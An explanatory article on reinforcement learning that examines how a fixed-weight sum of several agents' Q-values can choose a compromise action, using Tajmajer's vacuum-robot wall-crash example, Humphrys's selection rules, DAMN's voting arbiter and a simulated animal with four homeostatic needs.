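# Adding Q-values from several agents with fixed weights, and why the result can be an action none of them would choose

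## What does it mean to add up the Q-values of several agents?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. It observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Most of the theory assumes a single reward per step, but many real tasks have several conflicting goals. One way to handle them is to give each goal its own learner, have every learner score every possible action, and take the action with the highest weighted total. Researchers call the scores Q-values and the learners agents, although they all share one body.

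### One robot with three rewards

Tajmajer (2017), in *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values*, built a simulated vacuum cleaner of this sort. The robot moves around a flat map with walls, obstacles, 20 pieces of dirt and one to three charging areas. At each step it can move forward, turn left or turn right. Its battery starts at 1.0 and loses 0.001 per step. A run ends after 2,000 steps or when the battery is empty, which happens after 1,000 steps if the robot never recharges.

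Every action produces three rewards. The collision reward is −1 if the robot hits something and 0 otherwise. The dirt reward is +1 for each piece collected. The recharging reward is −1 for every step on which the battery is below 0.1, a tenth of the missing charge while the robot is charging, and 0 the rest of the time.

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next. For the robot, a full state would include its position and heading, the battery level and the location of every object. (Tajmajer's agents make do with a 50-by-50-pixel picture of the area in front of the robot.)

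The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The quantity to maximise is the discounted total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the action taken now. Tajmajer uses γ = 0.99, so a piece of dirt that the robot will pick up 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 today.

A policy is a rule that fixes what to do in each state. The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted total if the robot takes action a in state s *and then follows some given policy*. A Q-value is therefore undefined without an assumption about later actions, and most of the trouble with adding Q-values comes from this assumption. For example, a left turn towards a piece of dirt has a high Q-value if the robot will then drive on and collect it, and a low one if the robot will then turn away again.

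Once a learner has good Q-values, it can act by making the greedy choice, which is the action with the highest Q-value in the current state. This choice is optimal if the Q-values are those of the best possible policy.

### Two ways of learning a Q-value

A learner starts with arbitrary Q-values and corrects one of them after each step. Suppose the robot was in state s, took action a, received reward r and ended up in state s′. The Q-learning update is

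Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

where α is a step size between 0 and 1, and the maximum runs over all actions b available in the new state. The Sarsa update is the same except for one term:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action that the robot actually takes next. (The name spells out the ingredients: state, action, reward, state, action.)

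Q-learning and Sarsa can move the same estimate in opposite directions after the same experience. In an example with invented numbers, the dirt agent starts with Q(s, forward) = 0.4. The robot moves forward and collects nothing, so r = 0. In the new state there is dirt to the left, and the dirt agent's scores are 1.0 for turning left and 0.2 for going forward. The robot goes forward anyway. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, Q-learning moves the estimate towards 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9, raising it to 0.65. Sarsa moves it towards 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, lowering it to 0.29.

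For a single learner that always acts greedily, the next action is the one with the highest score, so the Q-learning and Sarsa updates have the same target. The targets differ when the learner sometimes takes another action, usually because it is exploring. In a well-known textbook exercise, a walker crosses a grid beside a cliff and chooses at random one time in ten. Q-learning finds the values of the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, and the walker's random moves keep sending it off the cliff. Sarsa takes those random moves into account and settles on a longer, safer path.

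When several agents share a body, the gap arises mainly because the next action depends on every agent's scores, rather than because of exploration. Q-learning trains each agent as if it alone will choose the later actions. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason Sarsa suits such systems better. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that agents trained with Sarsa reach a policy that is optimal for the whole system, while agents trained separately with Q-learning do not.

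### From three scores to one action

A Markov decision process with several objectives differs from an ordinary one only in that the reward and the value of a policy are lists of numbers, with one number per objective. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) points out that two such lists often can't be ranked, although two single numbers always can. One policy may collect more dirt while the other has fewer collisions, and neither is better until somebody decides how much a collision matters. A scalarisation function turns each list into a single number so that the policies can be ranked. The function is linear if that number is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list.

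For the cleaning robot, each action in each state has three Q-values, one from each agent. The fixed-weight sum is

Q_total(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + w₃Q₃(s, a)

with weights that are the same in every state. The component that receives the scores, computes the totals and picks the highest is the arbitrator. (Terminology varies. Russell and Zimdars write of subagents and an arbitrator, whereas Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call the same parts advisors and an aggregator.)

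Suppose the robot has dirt straight ahead, a wall close on its right and a charging area to its left. The scores below are again invented.

| Action | Collision avoidance | Dirt collection | Recharging | Total with weights 1, 1, 1 | Total with weights 3, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Move forward | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Turn right | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 |

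With equal weights, the robot moves forward. Compared with turning left, moving forward gains 0.4 on dirt but loses 0.1 on collisions and 0.2 on recharging, which leaves it 0.1 ahead. Tripling the collision weight increases the collision loss to 0.3, so the robot turns left instead. For given weights, the choice depends only on these differences between actions, so adding 100 to every score from the dirt agent would raise all the totals equally and leave the choice unchanged.

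The table also shows why the agents send complete lists of scores. If each agent named only its top action, turning left would win by two votes to one, and the result would not reflect that the dirt agent's gap was the largest of the three. Russell and Zimdars count sending complete lists as an advantage over designs in which the agents only recommend actions. However, the highest total can then go to an action that no agent ranks first. Tajmajer's example is a vacuum cleaner that drives straight into a wall because one agent favours turning left and another favours turning right.

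### Weighting rewards, weighting Q-values and averaging actions

People describe several different designs as "combining objectives with weights", and the differences matter.

The most common design has only one learner. The engineer multiplies each reward by its weight, adds the results into a single reward and trains the learner on that. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) says the engineer usually guesses some numbers, trains, looks at the behaviour, then changes the numbers and trains again. If the learner learns well, its policy is optimal for the weighted reward. But a change of priorities requires more training, and the single score explains little about the learner's choices. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking why a robot broke a vase and being told only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451.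 The useful answer is that swerving would have made a collision with the family dog slightly more likely.

The fixed-weight sum applies the weights later, to the Q-values of agents that have each learned from their own reward. This looks like the same calculation in a different order, and under one condition it is. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) includes a short proof that if every agent's Q-values refer to *the same policy*, their weighted sum is exactly the Q-value of the weighted reward under that policy. The reason is that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. (The agents must also use the same discount factor.)

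Q-learning agents do not meet that condition. The dirt agent calculates its scores as if the robot will go on collecting dirt as well as it can, the recharging agent calculates its scores as if the robot will head for the charger, and the robot cannot do both. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system built on this kind of sum, and states that the sum differs from the optimal Q-value of the combined reward and that acting on it is generally not optimal.

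Averaging the agents' actions is different from adding their Q-values. If one controller outputs "steer 20 degrees left" and another outputs "steer 20 degrees right", the average is to drive straight on, even though the calculation includes no Q-value for driving straight on. An arbitrator that adds Q-values selects only actions that all the agents have scored. Humphrys, whose thesis compares ways of selecting among agents that share a body, observes that merging actions makes sense only for certain types of action, such as motor speeds, which can be added and subtracted. Actions such as "recharge" and "pick up dirt" have no average. Engineers do blend actions when they are suitable. For example, in *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026) combine the commands of a path-following controller and an obstacle-avoiding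 controller into one drive command, using a learned number between 0 and 1 to set the mix.

### Why split the task at all?

A single learner with a weighted reward avoids the mismatch between policies, but one reason to train several agents is that they need smaller tables. In Simpkins and Isbell's example, a rabbit on a 5-by-5 grid has to avoid a wolf and find food. The rabbit, wolf and food can each be in 25 places, so a single learner faces 25³ = 15,625 states. An agent that only avoids the wolf can ignore the food, and an agent that only finds food can ignore the wolf, so each faces 25² = 625 states. With four possible moves, the single learner needs a table of 62,500 Q-values, while the two agents together need 5,000.

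The saving grows quickly with the number of objects. Laroche and colleagues use a simplified Pac-Man game with 76 positions, up to 75 fruits and two ghosts, which gives about 10²⁸ states. An agent responsible for a single fruit needs only the player's position and whether that fruit is still there.

Smaller problems also tend to be faster to learn. Van Seijen and colleagues tested this on a 10-by-10 grid where the player collects five fruits placed among ten possible locations. They gave one agent to each location and compared the result with a single learner that used an identical neural network. The split version did clearly better. It improved further when the researchers removed the inputs irrelevant to each agent, a change that made the single learner worse. The split version did best, though, when each agent's Q-values assumed *random* later actions. This assumption is crude, but every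 agent shared it, so the sum was a true Q-value for taking an action and then acting randomly.

A user can also change the priorities after training. Tajmajer argues that the owner of a cleaning robot should decide how to trade carefulness against cleanliness, and may want to switch a function off. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that must balance travel time against pollution. The price of pollution credits changes daily, and making a new plan every day would take too much computation.

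Tajmajer's results suggest that adjusting the weights works, but not reliably. He trained the agents with equal weights, applied after rescaling each agent's scores to run from 0 to 1. In the version with purely fixed weights, the robot averaged a collision penalty of 61.0 and collected 51.3 pieces of dirt. When he set the weights to 0.5 for collisions, 0.3 for dirt and 0.2 for recharging, the penalty fell to 35.7 and the dirt to 47.7, about what a user would hope for. When he instead set them to 0.5 for dirt, 0.2 for collisions and 0.3 for recharging, the penalty rose to 236.2 and the robot collected 49.8 pieces, slightly fewer than with equal weights.

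Whether the weights can be changed without retraining depends on how the agents update their Q-values. A Q-learning agent's Q-values do not depend on the weights, so they can be reused when the weights change, but they are calculated as if that agent alone will choose every later action. In Q-decomposition, as *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it, every agent uses a Sarsa-style update based on the arbitrator's policy. These Q-values reflect what the robot will actually do, but changing the weights changes the arbitrator's policy, so the agents then have to learn their Q-values again.

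## How does the vacuum cleaner end up driving into the wall?

Tajmajer argues that constant weights are not good enough, and bases this on a small worked example in which the robot drives into a wall.

### Two second choices add up to a winner

Tajmajer treats the agents' rescaled scores as votes, with 0 for an agent's worst action and 1 for its best. The example has two agents with equal weights and three possible actions.

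| Action | Collision avoidance | Cleaning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go straight | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Turn right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On its own, the collision agent would turn the robot right, and the cleaning agent would turn it left. Going straight has the highest total Q-value, so in Tajmajer's account the robot drives into the wall. He writes that both agents suggested a meaningful action but that "their sum is not meaningful at all", and concludes that constant weights do not solve the problem. He proposes weights that change with the situation, so that collision avoidance counts for more near a wall.

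Turning left gets the top score from one agent and the bottom score from the other, for a total of 1, and so does turning right. Going straight is both agents' second choice, and it wins if its two scores add up to more than 1. A compromise action is one that has the highest total even though no agent ranks it first.

The crash is hypothetical. Tajmajer does not report that his simulated robot ever produced these scores. He first uses the numbers to illustrate how to add two lists, for actions a₁, a₂ and a₃. He introduces the wall and the three directions afterwards, and only then says which list belongs to which agent. This order may explain why the numbers don't fit the story well.

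Researchers still commonly criticize weighted sums for this kind of failure. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) write that weighted summation in autonomous driving often produces policies that violate safety-critical constraints, so they arrange the objectives in a hierarchy instead. In Tajmajer's example, the robot would turn right under a strict hierarchy with collision avoidance at the top, but it would also turn right if collision avoidance had a moderately larger fixed weight.

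### The crash needs nearly equal weights

Suppose collision avoidance has weight w and cleaning has weight 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1. The totals become

left: 1 − w

straight: 0.6w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.1w

right: w

Going straight beats turning left if 0.5 + 0.1w > 1 − w, which means w > 5/11, or about 0.455. It beats turning right if 0.5 + 0.1w > w, which means w < 5/9, or about 0.556. The robot therefore goes straight only when w is between these two values, which is about a tenth of its possible range. Equal weights (w = 0.5) are almost exactly in the middle.

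| w (collision avoidance) | Left | Straight | Right | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.40 | Left |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Straight |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.60 | Right |

The robot turns right only if the collision weight is more than 1.25 times the cleaning weight. An owner who cares about the furniture would probably choose weights like these anyway, and such weights did reduce collisions in Tajmajer's simulation.

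In the first row of the table (w = 0.4), the robot turns left, the action to which the collision agent gives its lowest score, below going straight. Yet Tajmajer describes both turns as sensible ways of dealing with the wall, which would mean that a robot with *less* weight on collision avoidance also escapes the crash. Either turning left is the most dangerous of the three actions and the robot doesn't escape at w = 0.4, or turning left is safe and the collision agent's scores are wrong.

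Fixed weights apply in every state, and a ratio that works in front of this wall may well work badly elsewhere, which would support Tajmajer's method. An example with one state can't show this. It would take at least two states for which no single ratio gives a good action in both. Within one state, changing weights can't be told apart from fixed ones. Suppose that, in front of the wall, Tajmajer's method gave collision avoidance a weight of 1 and cleaning a weight of 0.5. The totals would be 0.5 for left, 0.85 for straight and 1 for right, and the robot would turn right. Fixed weights of 1 and 0.5 give the same totals.

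### Why does going straight get 0.6 from the collision agent?

An arbitrator that picks the highest total can pick the wall only if the agents have scored it fairly well. A robot that averages directions can steer toward a wall even when that direction scores badly. *A Fuzzy Logic Based Robot Navigation System* (Yen and Pfluger, 1992) describes a controller that scores every direction by the degree to which it is both desired and free of obstacles. One standard way to turn those scores into a steering command is to take the weighted average of the directions, but that average can be a badly scoring direction between two good ones.

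Yen and Pfluger avoided this by splitting the scores into separate regions and averaging only within the largest one. Picking the single highest score would also have avoided the gap in the middle, but they considered that method worse in general because it uses only the strongest rule. Tajmajer's arbitrator does pick the highest score, so its crash must have a different cause from the older one, although the two look alike. The collision agent contributes most to the winning total, 0.6 out of 1.1.

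This 0.6 conflicts with Tajmajer's own description. He explains that collision avoidance matters more here because a robot that makes no decision will hit the wall and receive a negative collision reward. Going straight is therefore the action that brings the penalty. An agent that has learned from this penalty should score going straight lowest, but in the example it scores turning left lower.

We can work out what the scores should be from the rewards in Tajmajer's simulation. The collision agent gets −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. Suppose the robot is directly in front of the wall and turns on the spot, which can't cause a collision because the simulated robot is round. Going straight earns −1 now and 0 later, provided the robot then turns away. Turning left or right earns 0 now and can earn 0 later. The collision agent's Q-values are therefore 0 for left, −1 for straight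 and 0 for right, which rescale to 1, 0 and 1.

The cleaning agent's scores are much more believable. Its reward ignores collisions, so if a bump leaves the robot where it was, the only cost to cleaning is one wasted step. Say that the best route to the dirt starts with a left turn and is worth V. Bumping into the wall first and then turning left is worth γV, where γ is the discount factor. Turning right first is worth γ²V, because the robot has to turn back before it can start. After rescaling, the score for going straight is

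(γV − γ²V) / (V − γ²V) = γ / (1 + γ)

With Tajmajer's γ of 0.99 this comes to 0.497. His figure of 0.5 is almost exactly right, though probably by accident.

Only the collision agent's scores need correcting, and with equal weights the totals are now as follows.

| Action | Collision avoidance | Cleaning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Go straight | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Turn right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

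The robot turns left, which avoids the wall and takes it towards the dirt. No other fixed weights would make it hit the wall either. With weight w on collision avoidance, turning left totals 1, going straight totals 0.5(1 − w) and turning right totals w, so turning left has the highest total for every w below 1.

The same reasoning covers any two agents with positive weights. Suppose the collision agent ranks the crash last and the cleaning agent's favourite is some other action. The collision agent scores that other action at least as high as the crash, and the cleaning agent scores it higher. The crash is then dominated, meaning that another action is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. A dominated action can't win a weighted sum with positive weights. So with two agents, the crash can win as a compromise only if the collision agent ranks something else below it.

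With three agents, the summed scores can favor a crash even if every agent's scores are correct. For example, suppose a light obstacle that the robot can push aside blocks a route to both dirt and a charger, while there is more dirt to the left and a closer charger to the right. The invented scores for left, straight and right are 1, 0 and 1 from the collision agent, 1, 0.8 and 0 from the cleaning agent, and 0, 0.8 and 1 from the recharging agent. With a weight of 0.5 on collision avoidance and 1 on each of the others, the totals are 1.5, 1.6 and 1.5, so the robot drives into the obstacle. Any collision weight above 0.6 prevents this. Here the weights are responsible, because they count collision avoidance half as much as each of the other two objectives. Tajmajer's example has only two agents, so it can't be a case of this kind.

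### A situation that fits the original numbers

There are situations in which 0, 0.6 and 1 would be reasonable scores from the collision agent. Suppose an obstacle stands close on the robot's left, the wall is still several steps ahead, and turning also carries the robot forward a little, as it does with a car. A left turn would have an even chance of clipping the obstacle. Going straight would have a one-in-five chance of scraping it, and turning right would be safe. With a cost of 1 per collision and no further collisions later, the Q-values are −0.5, −0.2 and 0, which rescale to exactly 0, 0.6 and 1. (Risks ten times smaller would give the same scores, since rescaling keeps only the proportions.)

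If the dirt lies on the left beyond the obstacle, going straight is a sensible way to reach it. The robot risks a scrape as it passes the obstacle, and then has free space on its left. By this time the wall is close, and the collision agent's scores have changed to 1, 0 and 1. If the cleaning agent still prefers left, the robot turns left.

Equal weights can fail if the obstacle continues along the robot's left side all the way to the wall. As the robot nears the wall, the collision agent's score for going straight falls towards 0. If the cleaning scores don't change, going straight stops winning once that score drops below 0.5, which happens before impact. Left and right are then tied at 1 each, even though the obstacle is on the left. With equal weights, the tie-breaking rule decides between them, whereas any extra weight on collision avoidance makes the robot turn right. Equal weights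 could therefore send the robot into the obstacle on its left, but Tajmajer's robot hits the wall ahead.

The robot picks a new action at every step, so a questionable total several steps from the wall does no damage if the agents correct their scores in time. Tajmajer's crash happens only if the collision agent keeps giving a good score to driving toward the wall until the last step.

### What else could cause the crash?

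Tajmajer's example shows that an action that both agents rank second can win a fixed-weight sum. It doesn't show that the weights caused the crash, since driving into the wall wins only because the collision agent rates it above one of the turns. When a real robot that adds Q-values drives into things, there are at least three other possible causes.

The first is a wrong assumption about future actions. Tajmajer uses Q-learning, so each agent calculates its scores as if it alone will choose the later actions. Suppose a robot needs three steps to brake and has one step to spare. The collision agent scores driving on as safe because the robot can still start braking on the next step. On that step, the collision agent gives its lowest score to driving on, but the other agents may outvote it, and then the robot can no longer stop in time. The earlier score was too high because it left out this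 possibility.

Rescaling is another possible cause. It can't change the order in which an agent ranks its actions, so it can't have made an agent rank driving into the wall above turning left in Tajmajer's example. But it makes small stakes count as much as large ones. In front of the wall, the gap between the collision agent's best and worst Q-values is 1. For the cleaning agent, with a single piece of dirt nearby, the gap between turning the correct way and the wrong way is only about 0.02. After rescaling, both gaps are 1.

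The remaining possible cause is estimation error, which is also the simplest explanation for a score of 0.6 directly in front of a wall. Tajmajer's agents are neural networks that estimate Q-values from a small picture, and such a network can misjudge a wall. His results suggest that this happened often. In one test of the version with fixed weights, he set the weight on collision avoidance to 1 and the other two to 0. The average collision penalty was 77.6, compared with 61.0 when all three agents had equal weights. Adding up Q-values cannot explain the collisions in that test, because only the collision agent's scores counted. If its estimates had been accurate, the penalty should have been close to zero. The agents had learned from experience gathered under equal weights, which may have left the collision agent with poor estimates for the situations it reached on its own.

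## Is an action that no agent proposed always a mistake?

An action that no agent ranks first can still be the best one available. Suppose a cleaning robot must choose among three routes, and its dirt agent and recharging agent give the routes these invented scores.

| Route | Dirt collection | Recharging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: across the dirty carpet | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B: straight to the charger | 0 | 10 | 10 |
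| C: along the carpet's edge to the charger | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Neither agent ranks route C first. If the arbitrator could pick only from the agents' first choices, it would take A or B, and one of the two objectives would score zero. With route C, each objective scores 8 out of a possible 10 points.

Route C also doesn't depend on carefully chosen weights. If dirt collection has weight w and recharging has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w for A, 10(1 − w) for B and 8 for C, so C has the highest total for every w between 0.2 and 0.8. In Tajmajer's example, going straight has the highest total for only about a tenth of the range of weights.

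A compromise action still needs the highest total to be chosen. If each agent had given C a score of 4, its total with equal weights would have been 8, and the robot would have taken A or B.

### The sum as a welfare function

Humphrys (1997), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, calls the unweighted version of this rule "Maximize Collective Happiness". In state x, the arbitrator picks the action a with the highest value of

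Q₁(x, a) + Q₂(x, a) + … + Qₙ(x, a)

He points out that the winning action may be one that none of the agents would have suggested. He also compares the rule to the utilitarian welfare function in economics, which judges an outcome by the sum of everyone's welfare. This sum ignores how welfare is distributed, so one agent receiving 100 while nine receive nothing counts the same as ten agents receiving 10 each.

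The same rule can be written in terms of losses. Let aᵢ be the action that agent i ranks first. The total loss from taking action a is then

Σ [Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − Qᵢ(x, a)]

The first term is the same for every action, so the action with the smallest total loss also has the highest total score. Route C has a total loss of 4, while A and B each have 10.

Humphrys prefers a rule that picks the action that minimizes the largest loss any single agent suffers. That rule also chooses route C, where the largest loss is 2 rather than 10. He considers compromise actions useful when some agent would otherwise face disaster, as long as the robot doesn't compromise all the time and leave every task unfinished.

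### A dominated action can't win

The guarantee that a dominated action can't win a weighted sum with positive weights takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose that action a has the highest total in state s, and that some other action b dominates it. Then Qᵢ(s, b) − Qᵢ(s, a) is at least 0 for every agent and above 0 for at least one. The total for b minus the total for a is

Σ wᵢ [Qᵢ(s, b) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

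All the weights are positive, so none of these terms is negative and at least one is positive. Action b therefore has a higher total than a, which contradicts the assumption that a has the highest total.

The weights must be positive. If an objective has weight 0, two actions can tie on all the others, and the arbitrator may pick the one that is worse for the ignored objective.

Min-max rescaling makes each agent's scores run from 0 to 1 in every state. It can change which non-dominated action wins, but it can't make a dominated action win, because each agent still ranks the actions in the same order. If an agent gives every action the same score, its scores can't be rescaled this way, so it can contribute 0 to every total.

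Some other ways of combining scores lack this guarantee. Humphrys considers multiplying the agents' Q-values instead of adding them. In his example, each of four agents gives one action a score of 0.1 and another a score of −0.2. The products are 0.0001 and 0.0016, because the four minus signs cancel out. The other two actions have products of zero or less, so the arbitrator picks the second action, even though every agent scores it below zero. He notes that the method works only if all the Q-values are positive.

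The guarantee applies to the agents' scores, but it also helps diagnose a crash. If the robot drives into a wall when another available action would have been better for every objective, at least one agent's scores must have been wrong, however many agents there are.

This reasoning holds only if a better action is available. A robot that is moving too fast to stop may have only bad actions left, and then a collision doesn't show that the current scores are wrong. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, and a robot can make a series of choices that each look reasonable and still achieve nothing.

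### One agent against six

Humphrys expects summing to work badly when there are many agents, because many mild preferences can outweigh a single strong one. In his example, seven agents choose between two actions.

| Action | Agent 1 | Agents 2 to 7, each | Total | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 28 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 30 | 10 |

Action 2 has the highest sum, so the robot takes it. Each of the other six agents gains 2 points, and agent 1 loses everything. Humphrys infers from the large gap in agent 1's scores that the loss must be permanent. If the robot could take action 2 and return soon afterwards to collect the reward of 10, agent 1's score for action 2 would be about γ² × 10, which is 8.1 with γ = 0.9. He argues that if the loss is permanent, action 2 may be a poor choice even for someone who wants the highest total reward, because agent 1 can no longer contribute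 to it.

This argument is weaker than it looks because a Q-value already includes future rewards. Agent 1's score of 0 therefore accounts for everything it will fail to collect later. If all the scores are accurate for what the robot will actually do, action 2 does bring more total discounted reward, and subtracting those missed rewards would count them twice.

The objection is stronger if the scores are inaccurate. Each of the six agents may have calculated its 5 points by assuming that it alone will choose the later actions, but the robot can't follow six different plans. If those six scores are each more than a third of a point too high and the rest are correct, action 1 is actually the better choice.

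An owner might also reject the sum itself. Few people would accept a robot falling down the stairs in return for slightly better performance on six other tasks. Giving agent 1 a weight above 1.2 would make action 1 win here, but it would also strengthen agent 1 in every other state, including those where little is at stake. Humphrys makes the same objection to the similar idea of increasing agent 1's rewards.

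His preferred rule picks action 1, because its largest loss is 2. However, he also gives an example where the sum does better.

| Action | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Total | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 2.98 | 1 |

Action 4 gives three of the four agents almost everything they could have had, and it has the highest total by a wide margin. Comparing actions only by their largest loss doesn't help here, because under every action some agent loses a full point. By that rule, the arbitrator could just as well pick action 3, which leaves three agents with nothing.

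Humphrys thinks such situations will be rare because the agents' critical moments will fall in different states, so usually one agent faces disaster while the others have little at stake. That is plausible for a robot with largely unrelated goals, but less so if one event, such as a flat battery, ruins several goals at once. He compared several selection methods in a simulated house robot, but he did not test the sum or any other collective method. His expectation that collective methods would perform worse rests on examples like these.

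### Can summing leave every task unfinished?

Humphrys also argues that summing can lead to dithering, in which the robot keeps changing direction and never finishes anything. Suppose agent 1 can collect a reward r immediately if the robot takes action 1, or one step later if it takes action 2. Agent 1 then gives action 1 a score of r and action 2 a score of γr. Several other agents are far from their own rewards and favour action 2. Each gives action 2 a score of γⁿr and action 1 a score of γⁿ⁺¹r, because action 1 would delay its reward by one step.

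With m of these distant agents, action 2 wins the sum if their combined gain is larger than agent 1's loss:

m(γⁿr − γⁿ⁺¹r) > r − γr

Dividing both sides by r(1 − γ) leaves mγⁿ > 1. With γ = 0.9 and rewards ten steps away, γⁿ is about 0.35, so three distant agents are enough to make the robot move away from a reward it could have collected at once. A single distant agent is never enough, because γⁿ is less than 1, so a robot with only two goals of equal value would finish the nearer one first.

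Leaving the nearby reward isn't necessarily a mistake. If the other agents' distant rewards are all in the same place, the robot can go there and collect all of them, which gives a higher total reward. But if the agents agree on the next step and need different routes after it, the robot sets off, gets close to one agent's reward, and is then pulled away by the others. In Humphrys's worst case, this happens to every agent in turn, and the robot never collects any reward, although it takes the action with the highest total Q-value at every step.

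In both the outvoted agent and dithering robot examples, the winning action is the first choice of most of the agents, so neither is an example of a bad compromise. Restricting the arbitrator to actions that some agent ranks first would therefore not prevent either problem, and it would rule out good compromises like route C.

### Adding scores and averaging actions

People probably distrust compromise actions largely because some robots average "left" and "right" into "straight", even when there is an obstacle ahead. If a robot adds the agents' scores for each action instead, a low score for going straight can keep it from hitting the obstacle.

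Robotics researchers built vote-adding systems of this kind in the 1990s. *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes a Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, in which separate modules vote on every possible action. An arbiter combines the votes and selects an action "without the need to average commands". Carnegie Mellon University used the architecture on its Navlab vehicles, with modules for tasks such as following roads, avoiding obstacles and heading for a destination.

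For steering, each module gives every available turn a vote between −1 and +1. The arbiter multiplies the votes by the modules' weights, adds them and finds the turn with the highest total. In one illustration, one module gives its highest vote to a curvature of 0.040 (curvature is 1 divided by the turning radius), and another gives its highest vote to driving straight, a curvature of 0. The highest total is at 0.035. The arbiter then smooths the totals and interpolates between neighbouring options to get a final command of 0.033. Neither module ranked that turn first, but it is a gentler version of the turn one module favoured. A plain average of the two modules' first choices would be 0.020.

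Adding votes can still produce the same result as averaging if the modules score the middle highly. DAMN's goal-seeking module, for example, spreads its votes in a bell curve around its preferred turn, so nearby turns also get votes. Suppose two equally weighted modules do this with curves of height 1, one centred 20 degrees to the left and the other 20 degrees to the right.

| Width of each curve (standard deviation) | Total for 20° left | Total for straight | Total for 20° right |
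|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 25° | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.28 |

The robot turns one way or the other when the curves are narrow and goes straight when they are wide. For two equal bell curves, the middle has the highest total whenever each curve's standard deviation is at least half the distance between their centres. With wide curves, both modules rate going straight as a good second choice, which may be accurate on an open field and wrong in front of a wall.

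An obstacle module can supply the missing information. If it votes −1 for going straight and +1 for both turns, with the same weight as the other modules, the totals for the wide curves become 2.28, 0.45 and 2.28, so the robot avoids the wall. DAMN's obstacle module similarly votes against turns that lead into an obstacle, and more strongly if the impact would come soon.

This may explain why DAMN didn't need finely tuned weights. The vehicle reached its goals and avoided obstacles with weights of 0.75 for obstacle avoidance and 0.25 for goal seeking, and also with 0.9 and 0.1. The obstacle votes grew stronger as a collision came closer, so avoiding one didn't depend on the weights alone. But engineers designed those votes by hand, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to learn its scores from rewards.

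Humphrys regards DAMN's method as similar to his own sum and criticises it on the same grounds. He thinks a module needs a different weight in each state to take control at critical moments, and that DAMN has no automatic way of finding those weights.

### A simulated animal with four needs

Learned Q-values can also work well in a plain sum. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested this with a simulated animal that has to keep four internal levels, such as food and water, close to a target.

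The animal lives on a grid with a different resource concentrated around each of its four corners. It can move in four directions, and it sees the amount of each resource in the 3-by-3 area around it, as well as its own level of each. Each level starts at 0.5 and has a target of 5. A level rises when the animal stands where the matching resource is plentiful and otherwise falls by 0.004 per step. The resources never run out, but staying in one corner lets the other three levels fall. The animal has a single life of 30,000 steps to learn.

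The researchers compared two designs with about 1.09 million adjustable parameters each. One was a single Q-learning network with one reward for all four needs. The other had a separate Q-learning network for each need and added the four Q-values for each move without weighting or rescaling them. Apart from occasional random moves, the animal chose the move with the highest total.

The modular animal needed almost no deliberate exploration. Learners of this kind usually begin by moving at random and gradually do so less often. The single network did better when this period was longer, up to 10,000 steps, the longest tested. The modular animal matched or beat the best single networks even when the period lasted only one step and the chance of a random move was 1% from then on.

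Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules explore for each other. When the animal goes to drink, the food module gets experience of places it would not have visited by itself. An action that a module would never have proposed can therefore help it learn, even if the action brings it no immediate reward. A module can benefit in this way whenever it is overruled, whether or not the chosen action is a compromise that no module ranked first. The researchers don't report how often such compromises were chosen.

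They also tested how the animals coped with a sudden change by fixing one of the four levels at 20 halfway through the run, far above any value the networks had encountered. The modular animal kept the other three levels steady, but the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

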